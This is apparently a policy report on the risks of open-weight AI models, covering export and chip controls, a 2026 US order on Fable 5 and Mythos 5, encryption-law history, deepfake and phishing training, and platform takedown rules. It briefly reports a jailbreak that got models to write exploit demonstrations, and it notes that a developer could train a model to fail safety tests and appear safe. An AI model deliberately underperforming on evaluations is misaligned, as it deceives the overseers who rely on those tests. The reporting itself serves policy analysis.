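American officials have considered acting against the Chinese models directly. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting them and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table". MacCarthy's article in Tech Policy Press reports that officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models.

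A domestic ban would bind American businesses, universities and download sites, few of which are likely to launch attacks, as Amodei pointed out. It would not reach criminals abroad, and criminals in the United States could get the model files from a Chinese site such as ModelScope. The ban would also hurt some defenders, such as Hugging Face's investigators, who relied on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. It might still make American companies less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but that is a separate aim from preventing misuse.

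Export controls work in the other direction, by requiring a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the rule covered only certain closed models and exempted any model whose weights were public. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

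A rule like this can stop domestic companies from selling valuable model weights to a hostile government, but it suits open models badly. Publishing a file online makes it available in every country at once, so requiring an export licence for each foreign recipient amounts to banning publication. Another article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access. It adds that export controls do little about misuse at home.

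### Slowing foreign developers

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because few companies can make them and nobody can copy them like a file. American-led restrictions already keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

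Chip controls apply to chip companies and Chinese developers. Few harmful users belong to either group, but the controls may make them wait longer for a capable model. The length of any delay depends on how quickly better algorithms make up for missing chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a third of its rival's computing power but equally good algorithms would reach the same ability about seven months later. At fiftyfold, the top of their range, the delay would be a little over three months.

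Trade restrictions don't stop a company from publishing the models it manages to train. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then usually known as Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, which limited what American companies could sell to it. Seventeen months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

Chip shortages may encourage open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve customers and train their next models with the same limited supply of chips. If they publish the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware. Chip controls could delay Chinese models while giving developers another reason to publish them, and nobody has measured which effect matters more.

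Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can partly offset the shortage. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A closed provider can respond by checking customers' identities, closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. A government can also punish the companies involved.

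These measures apply to developers who copy models through distillation, and affect criminals only by delaying the next open model. The length of that delay is unknown because no public study separates the contribution of distillation from that of the Chinese developers' own research. Enforcement is also difficult because a distiller's requests for help with a program look much like other users' requests, and the distiller can spread them across thousands of accounts.

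Hedlin proposes that closed developers sell distillation rights to American companies that publish open models. This would give users an alternative to Chinese models and might help spread better safeguards. It would also shorten the capability lag, which the other measures are meant to lengthen.

### The June 2026 directive

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that an export control can reach a model that stays on its developer's servers. The order barred foreign nationals from access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national within the country as a "deemed export". Whether that idea covers a hosted model is debatable, since customers receive its answers but not its weights.

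On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted all the controls. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Department told the company that a licence was "no longer required". According to DW, the conditions included a commitment to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

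The order was fully obeyed, but other models could easily reproduce the behaviour that had caused the alarm. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the open Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same exploit demonstration. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

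The government may have worried more broadly that a more serious jailbreak might give attackers something new, because the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do things that Kimi K2.7 could not. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had a strong incentive to describe the finding as minor. On the reading most favourable to the government, the order gave the company 18 days to build a better filter before anyone found a worse jailbreak.

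The order also cut off people defending computer systems in allied countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union gained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. The institute doubts that tighter restrictions can fully prevent such technology from spreading.

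If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the government would have acted three days after publication, when people around the world could already have had copies.

### China's draft export list

Since most of the strongest open models are Chinese, Beijing is better placed than Washington to restrict them. Chinese officials began talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June 2026 about limits on foreign access, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

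On 16 October two ministries published a draft update to China's catalogue of controlled technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the update would add 40 entries, 23 of them on AI. Of the 40, 14 would prohibit exports and 26 would restrict them by requiring exporters to get permission. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that this is a routine revision aimed at no particular country.

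The prohibitions cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for uses such as national defence. The restrictions, which are more relevant to open weights, could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

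AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces. This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which cut off access to hosted models. The Chinese approach fits the risk better in one respect, because published weights, unlike hosted access, cannot be withdrawn.

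The rules' effect depends on how officials use the simplified licence. If they approve every application, Chinese models will keep appearing as before. If they refuse the strongest ones, the capability lag could grow considerably. Developers could also easily avoid a size-based limit by publishing a smaller distilled model, unless officials judged its capabilities to be world-leading.

The list was still a draft on 29 October, when EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported that exporters had been required to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. China does not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

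### Could the United States and China agree on testing?

An agreement between the two countries would cover nearly all the leading open models, which neither can do alone. They have made some progress. Chan mentions talks on AI safety and plans for a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. But these notices would come after an incident, when it might be too late to withhold the weights.

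Webster sees an unresolved tension in Chinese policy, because in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Open releases have brought Chinese companies users, investors and prestige. Webster doubts that Beijing will stop them out of fear of dissidents, because the state already monitors the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise. He thinks Beijing is more likely to stop them because of a cyber threat to Chinese interests. If so, the American and Chinese governments share at least one concern, since a model that can break into hospital networks in the United States can probably do the same in China.

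Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate from a stronger position if it had leading open models of its own, because a proposal to restrict a kind of model that only China publishes might look like an attempt to damage a competitor. He compares sharing safety methods to the nuclear safety help the United States gave the Soviet Union and later Russia.

Under a modest agreement, each country could run the same tests on its own models before publication and share the results. Open weights make part of this easy to verify, because the other country can download the model later and repeat the tests. That would expose a false result, but only after the weights were public. Agreeing on the tests would be harder. A good test of hacking or biological ability contains knowledge that neither government wants to give the other, and a developer that knew the questions in advance could train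 its model to fail them and so appear safe.

### What happened to encryption controls

The United States tried to stop software from spreading abroad long before it considered restricting model weights. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a State Department licence. Companies could usually export only weakened products, often with 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

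In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong email encryption. Others put it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which people could lawfully export. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. By 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

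The controls kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products for several years, but they also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

The best-known legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused him permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle and an academic paper describing it. A district court held that the source code, like the paper, was speech under the First Amendment. It also held that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

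An appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that applicants could face indefinite delays and that courts could not properly review a refusal. But the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and in January 2000, before any rehearing, the government relaxed its rules. The panel's decision therefore never became binding precedent.

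Later courts accepted that code can be speech but did not give it complete protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

### Do model weights count as speech?

No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The district court in *Bernstein* relied on the fact that people can read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, so Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

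Another argument concerns the model's outputs. Salib (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, points out that developers build these systems to say almost anything, including things that neither the developer nor the user has thought of or agrees with, and concludes that the outputs are nobody's protected speech. The First Amendment still applies, but less strictly, when a government burdens human speech by regulating the tools people use for it.

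An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", though it acknowledges that this is contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling reason for a restriction and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. A restriction aimed at a model's function would more likely face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and cannot burden much more speech than necessary.

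A law's purpose may matter more than whether model weights count as speech. Even Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defends safety regulation, accepts that some laws regulating models could be unconstitutional. A ban on models that criticise the president would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment than a limit on models that can break into company networks.

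A ban on Chinese models also raises a First Amendment issue, because Americans have some right to receive foreign speech, even though foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights themselves. The Supreme Court recognised this right in 1965, when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad. In January 2025 the court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, relying mainly on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. That reason is much weaker for banning a downloaded model, because its user can run it without sending anything to China.

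### A permit system that could survive in court

Mark and Scher think that restricting open release would be an administrative prior restraint, despite their doubts about whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that because the law is unclear, any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections from the start.

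The usual model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Together with later decisions on permits, it suggests four features for a licensing law:

- Specific criteria, such as a score on a named test after fine-tuning, so that officials can't refuse a model because they dislike its developer or its political answers.
- A short, fixed deadline for the decision.
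- A quick ruling by a court if the government wants to block publication.
- A duty on the government to go to court and prove its case, so that the developer doesn't have to prove the model is safe.

The Supreme Court has been less demanding of permit systems that don't depend on what a speaker says, such as those for events in a public park. A permit based only on hacking ability might qualify for this looser standard. Including all four protections would be safer, but a short deadline would leave the regulator little time for thorough tests. *Freedman* allows a brief hold while a court decides. Under a bill that leaves the decision to a judge, such as Anthropic's leaked draft, that hold could prevent publication during the case.

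### Where the comparison with encryption fails

The greatest difference is the cost of production. One programmer with a home computer could write PGP from published mathematics, so a government could not identify everyone able to produce strong encryption. Developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can do it, and their governments know who they are. A restriction that applied to all of them before they published their models could work far better than the rule that failed to contain PGP.

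The most capable open models also cost more to run than PGP, which worked on an ordinary personal computer. Webster notes that these models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to operate at full capacity. Attackers can rent that hardware or pay a hosting company for access, as AISI's prices show, but the business they deal with might notice them.

Once published, model weights spread much as PGP did. The cost advantage also fades. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year and chip prices stay the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.8 million in two years, which many more companies in many more countries could afford.

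## User awareness: spotting fakes, resisting scams and training

Teaching people to protect themselves avoids the problem of foreign models. Someone who receives a fake video or a fraudulent request doesn't need to know whether the model behind it was open or closed, where it was made, or how old it is. A government can also start a public campaign within weeks, without passing a law, and the campaign can address fakes and scams made with models that nobody can recall.

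User awareness is meant to help people notice that a picture or voice is synthetic, doubt a request for money or a password, or check a claim before sharing it. Researchers have run trials on all three, with quite different results.

### How well people spot fakes

People are little better at spotting deepfakes than they would be by guessing. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. The margins of error for all these figures included 50%.

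Fakes from newer image generators can be easier to spot than those from older ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people photos of faces, half of them synthetic. Before any training, people judged about 57% of single photos correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 model, compared with 78% for GPT-5 and 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight model from 2024. The newer fakes often looked too polished, while StyleGAN2's mistakes were in small details such as mismatched earrings. The researchers used the pictures as the models produced them, whereas a fraudster can pick the best of many and retouch it.

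Fake videos are getting harder to spot. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips of people speaking. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes, which came from seven generators released in 2025 and 2026. The same volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made largely with older methods, such as face swapping.

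| Generator | Weights | Fakes caught, made from a text description | Fakes caught, made from a real first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Closed | 77% | Not tested |
| Wan 2.6 | Closed | 75% | Not tested |
| Kling 3.0 | Closed | 58% | Not tested |
| Veo 3.1 | Closed | 47% | Not tested |
| Wan 2.2 | Open | 52% | 34% |
| LTX 2.3 | Open | 45% | 25% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Open | 43% | 46% |

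The volunteers called 25% of LTX's picture-based fakes fake, but they also called 24% of the real clips fake, so they could not tell those fakes from real footage. Starting from a real picture is also the obvious way to fake a particular person. The open models' clips were at least as hard to spot as those from most of the closed models, although each figure rests on only about 100 to 130 judgements, and the closed models made no clips of official statements.

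Fakes might be easier to spot in longer clips with sound. In a study described by the University of Florida (2026), people did no better than chance at spotting fake photos of faces, while computer programs were up to 97% accurate. On videos, the programs did no better than chance and people beat them. Results evidently depend a good deal on which fakes the researchers choose.

### Training people to look closely

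*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports the largest of the recent trials with an untrained comparison group. The researchers recruited 1,200 Americans and gave most of them one of five short lessons. People with no lesson caught 61.3% of the fake images. Written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised this to 68.8%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74.3%. The other three lessons (a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work) made no significant difference.

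Two weeks later, the group that had seen the illustrated tips caught 68.4% of fakes, compared with 63.5% for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost a third of the participants had dropped out by then, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting benefit. Some lessons had reduced people's stated willingness to share fakes, but that effect had also disappeared after two weeks.

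The illustrated tips may have made people more suspicious of real photos. People who saw them recognised 80% of real photos, compared with 84% in the untrained group. Geissler and colleagues write that their lessons maintained trust in real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive and could not rule out a fall of as much as nine percentage points.

Guo and colleagues found the same problem with general lessons. They taught some people the errors common to all five generators in their study, and others the errors of the one generator they would be tested on. The specific lesson raised accuracy on single photos from 82% to 94% when the fakes came from GPT-5, while the general lesson barely changed it. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%, because people began to reject real photos. Someone scrolling a news feed doesn't know which generator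 to look for, so a public campaign would have to teach something closer to the general lesson.

Their results lasted better. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. But the study had no untrained group, and its main follow-up test reused photos people had already seen, though results on new photos were similar.

More intensive training can help professionals without making them distrust everything. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US government analysts before and after a 30-minute expert talk. Half saw the two sets of images in reverse order, so the researchers could compare trained and untrained performance on the same pictures. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Most of the gain came from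 real photos, and the 4-point gain on fakes could have been chance. The analysts had unlimited time to judge the images. The researchers tested them straight after the talk, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasted.

Such skills could matter to organisations that have to act on pictures. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Better-trained staff might have doubted the picture, but they would still have needed to inspect the bridge, because ignoring a real collapse would have been far worse than a delay.

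In the studies that Diel and colleagues pooled, people who had training or other help, such as AI support, were still wrong about one time in three, with an accuracy of 65%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) puts that accuracy figure at 62% for faces.

### Why most flagged videos would be real

Laboratory tests make human judgement look more useful than it would be online, because about half of the items in a typical test are fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the videos in someone's feed are fake. The viewer catches 60% of the fakes but wrongly flags 20% of the real videos. Out of 10,000 videos:

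- 100 are fake, and the viewer flags 60 of them.
- 9,900 are real, and the viewer flags 1,980 of them.

Of the 2,040 flagged videos, only 60 are fake, or about 3%. The general formula is:

share of flagged videos that are fake = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all videos that are fake, h is the share of fakes the viewer catches, and f is the share of real videos the viewer wrongly flags. The rates that Shykula and colleagues measured give an even lower figure, about 2%. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake clips, about 69% of the clips the same viewers flagged would be fake.

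Catching more fakes hardly helps. A viewer who caught 90% of them would still be right only about 4% of the time when calling a picture fake. If false alarms fell from 20% to 5% instead, that figure would rise to 11%, so it matters whether a lesson makes people suspicious of real pictures.

A viewer's flags are more often correct when fakes are common. If half of all unexpected, urgent requests for gift cards are fraudulent, 75% of those the original viewer flagged would be frauds. The content of a request can therefore be a better reason for suspicion than the look of a video. But the viewer would still miss 40% of the frauds.

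### Prebunking and media literacy

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it, usually with a weakened example and an explanation of the trick. It does not require them to notice that a picture or text is synthetic. For example, a video might show how a speaker presents two extreme choices as the only ones available. This trick works the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the speech.

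In 2022 a team led by Jon Roozenbeek at the University of Cambridge tested such videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of showing them, the researchers asked both viewers and users who had not seen the videos to name the technique used in a sample headline. More than 22,000 people answered, and the viewers did about 5% better. The advertisements were cheap, at roughly five cents a view. However, the question did not measure whether viewers believed or shared less misinformation afterwards.

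The effect of prebunking seems to fade without reinforcement. In trials of an online game that teaches similar techniques, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the benefit lasted at least three months in players who took regular tests, but disappeared within two months in those who did not.

Researchers also dispute what these games teach. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier trials in 2023 and concluded that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, without getting better at telling the two apart. If that is right, some of the games' reported success comes from general distrust.

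Media literacy lessons teach broader habits, such as checking who published a story. Kamali and colleagues describe a 2020 trial, led by Andrew Guess, of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell false headlines from mainstream ones by 26.5%, but the effect weakened over the following weeks. They also slightly reduced Americans' belief in the mainstream headlines, though by less than in the false ones. In a part of rural India where few people used social media, the tips had no effect.

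Advice to check stories online is sensible, but it can backfire. In experiments published in 2024, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that searching online to check a false story could make people more likely to believe it. Searching for the story's own wording may bring up other unreliable sites that repeat it.

These trials mostly used ordinary headlines and posts rather than AI-generated ones. The techniques are similar enough that the results probably apply to both, but a small improvement in recognising tricks is weak evidence that harm falls.

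### Phishing training at work

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Language models can write them fluently in almost any language, so bad spelling is no longer a reliable warning. Employers have trained staff to resist phishing for about two decades, and researchers can measure how people behave as well as what they know.

Many employers use embedded training, in which they send staff a fake phishing email and show a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly tests in 2023. The hospital group randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

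On average, trained employees' click rate on phishing emails was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The email's subject mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a fake password reset, but 31% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had just taken the compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

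A gain that small does little to protect an organisation, because an attacker may need only one click. If an email reaches 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. Cutting each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces this only to 82%.

The result was weak partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one and left. They may have been more careful to begin with, although finishing a plain web page of advice brought no such benefit.

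The best contrary evidence comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies. The share of successful test attacks fell by almost half within six months. Among employees who failed a test and then finished the required lesson, repeat mistakes were on average 70% less likely. The companies combined repeated tests with compulsory training, which may explain part of the difference from San Diego. But the figures describe change over time, not a difference from an untrained group, so a few emails that were easier to spot could produce a similar fall, given how widely click rates varied in San Diego.

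Other large studies found results similar to San Diego's or worse. Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe one that followed 14,000 employees for 15 months, in which people who received embedded training clicked phishing links more often than those who received none. A smaller follow-up by the team that ran that study found a modest benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well, so the benefit may come from the reminder.

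*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 phishing tests at an American university. It estimates that clicking and then seeing a lesson made an employee 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next test. Everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so the study cannot separate the lesson's effect from the click's. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson explained the emotional pressure in the email or encouraged people to report suspicious messages. A report from one employee can also warn the security team before others click.

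A wider review, which pooled 69 studies of cybersecurity training, points to the same gap between knowledge and behaviour (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024). Training improved knowledge and attitudes by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimated effect on behaviour was about a third as large, and its margin of error included zero. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that trainers had become very good at changing the "precursors to behaviour, but not the actual behaviour".

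### Checking without having to spot anything

Some habits protect people even when a fake voice is perfect, because they don't depend on how the caller sounds. Someone who gets a call that seems to be from a relative in trouble can hang up and ring the relative's usual number. A family can agree on a code word, and a company can require a second person to approve every large payment.

In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and at first suspected phishing. After a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, the employee no longer suspected fraud and sent about $25 million to criminals. The same year, a Ferrari executive received calls from someone who sounded like the chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung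 up.

The Arup employee rightly suspected fraud but dropped the suspicion after seeing convincing faces. Calling the finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed it.

There is less direct evidence on such habits than on phishing lessons. In the closest trial, which Hydari and colleagues cite, researchers taught people at an American university to pause before acting on a request, ask whether it made sense and check with someone they trusted. Afterwards, 7.5% of them responded to a test phishing email, compared with 13.4% of those in a control group. The difference was bigger than in San Diego, but the trial was much smaller and used only one test email.

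Checking habits don't help against romance scams, because the victim has never had a genuine number to call. People also skip checks when they are frightened or busy, and scammers try to make them both. As an invented example, suppose call-backs could stop 60% of losses to impersonation scams, half of the targets remember to make them, and scammers recover 20% of the blocked losses with a different story. Call-backs would then prevent 24% of the losses (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8).

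Compliance is the weakest figure in that sum, but a company can raise it by building the check into its systems. If the bank will not release a large payment without a second approval, it matters much less whether a tired employee remembers the training. Families have no equivalent safeguard, although a bank can delay an unusual transfer and phone the customer.

### People who were never deceived

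Awareness works only when the person who might be fooled can also prevent the harm. Sexual deepfakes do harm even when everyone knows they are fake, so teaching a victim's classmates or colleagues to spot synthetic images would change little. Lessons could instead explain the harm and legal penalties to people who might make or share such images, but the detection trials did not test that.

Advice to keep photos private offers little protection. Hawkins and his co-authors found that a deepfake model can be made with as few as 20 pictures, and many people have that many online because of their jobs or friends. The advice also makes victims responsible for preventing someone else's abuse.

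The public can do even less about attacks on infrastructure. Patients cannot protect a hospital's network by being careful with their email. Staff can help by reporting phishing, but that doesn't help when the attacker doesn't need anyone to click. The intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, began with a malicious dataset.

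## Social media platforms: removal, image matching and labels

User awareness does little to help the victim of a sexual deepfake, but social media companies can remove the image after the victim reports it. They can also compare new uploads with images they already know about and label synthetic media for viewers. Removal and matching work the same way whether the image came from an open or a closed model, but labelling often depends on which kind was used.

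### Removal within 48 hours

To have an image removed, a victim must find the post, fill in the platform's form and state that she did not consent. The platform then checks the request, deletes the image and looks for copies. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces this duty, says platforms must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can cost a company $53,088, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

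Some evidence suggests that companies act faster under legal pressure. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, describes an audit led by Qiwei Li of the University of Michigan. The researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people to X. They reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, and none of the others in three weeks.

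A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice may have to pay damages, while X faced no comparable penalty for ignoring its own rule. Many victims can't file a copyright notice, because the photographer usually owns the rights to a photograph. The audit covered one company before the new duty applied, so it supports setting a legal deadline but doesn't show whether X now meets it.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the law's deadline and found a way to report a sexual deepfake on all but one, Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting methods were hard to use. Bluesky, for example, appeared to accept reports only from people with an account, which makes reporting harder for victims who don't have one.

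Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to publish data on how they handle requests under the Act. No overall figures for requests, removals or removal times appear to be public.

Enforcement has begun. The day after the deadline, the FTC warned a dozen unnamed companies that they appeared not to be complying, though it made no formal finding against them (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). In June the Justice Department seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). The first sentence under the Act's criminal provisions came in September, when a man got 15 years in prison (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). His crimes also involved real images and threats of violence, so the sentence is a poor guide to what someone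 would get for a deepfake alone. None of this shows whether fewer people became victims.

### British and European rules

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content and to take it down quickly once they know about it. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that an act passed in April 2026 added a 48-hour limit for intimate images, which also applies to search engines. A UK government policy paper says the duty includes content that is "substantially the same" as the reported image. The American duty is narrower and might not cover a slightly cropped copy.

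The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10% of their global revenue, and anyone who defies its formal order to remove such images commits a crime. In September Ofcom (2026) promised to consult by the end of the year on updating its codes of practice to reflect the 48-hour limit.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer a way to report illegal content and to decide on reports promptly, but it sets no fixed number of hours. A platform that knows about illegal content but is slow to act can lose its protection from liability. The act protects uploaders more than the American law does, since a platform must explain a removal and most platforms must offer an appeal. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, for instance by labelling deepfakes. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

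Whether a sexual deepfake is illegal still depends largely on national law. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state to criminalise sharing such deepfakes, but governments have until June 2027 to comply.

### Matching copies of a known image

Deleting a post achieves little if somebody uploads the same picture again. Platforms can detect the copy with a hash, a short code calculated from the image.

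A cryptographic hash is a code that identifies an exact file. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, so an abuser can avoid a match by cropping the picture or saving it again. A perceptual hash can still match a picture after small changes. PDQ, a free perceptual hashing method from Meta, shrinks the picture to a small grey version, measures its broad pattern of light and dark, and turns that pattern into 256 ones and zeros. Two copies of a photo that differ only in size or compression get nearly the same code. A platform might treat two images as a match if about 31 or fewer of the 256 digits differ.

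The leading database for adults is StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL. A person who fears an image will spread selects it on their own phone or computer, which calculates its hash. Only the hash goes to the database, and participating platforms compare it with their users' uploads. SWGfL's chief executive, David Wright, told a UK Parliament committee that the charity built the tool for people threatened with exposure. It can therefore work before anyone posts the image, unlike a removal request.

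Hash matching misses a newly generated image because a hash records the pattern of one picture, not who is in it. If an abuser generates the same woman in another pose, the light and dark areas fall in different places and about half the hash's digits will differ. The platform can't recognise the new picture until somebody finds it and adds its hash. With a fine-tuned open model, the abuser can make hundreds of new pictures in an evening. Matching can therefore limit how far one image spreads, but it can't stop a determined person from making more.

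By November 2025 StopNCII held hashes for 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and had supported more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). These totals show how many people sought protection, but the announcement doesn't include the number of uploads the platforms blocked, which would better show whether those people were protected.

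In its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom judges image matching effective at detecting shared images and predicts that wider use will materially reduce the abuse on the platforms that adopt it. Since 30 September, its codes have recommended matching for certain services. Any of these services that don't use it must show that they protect users equally well by other means.

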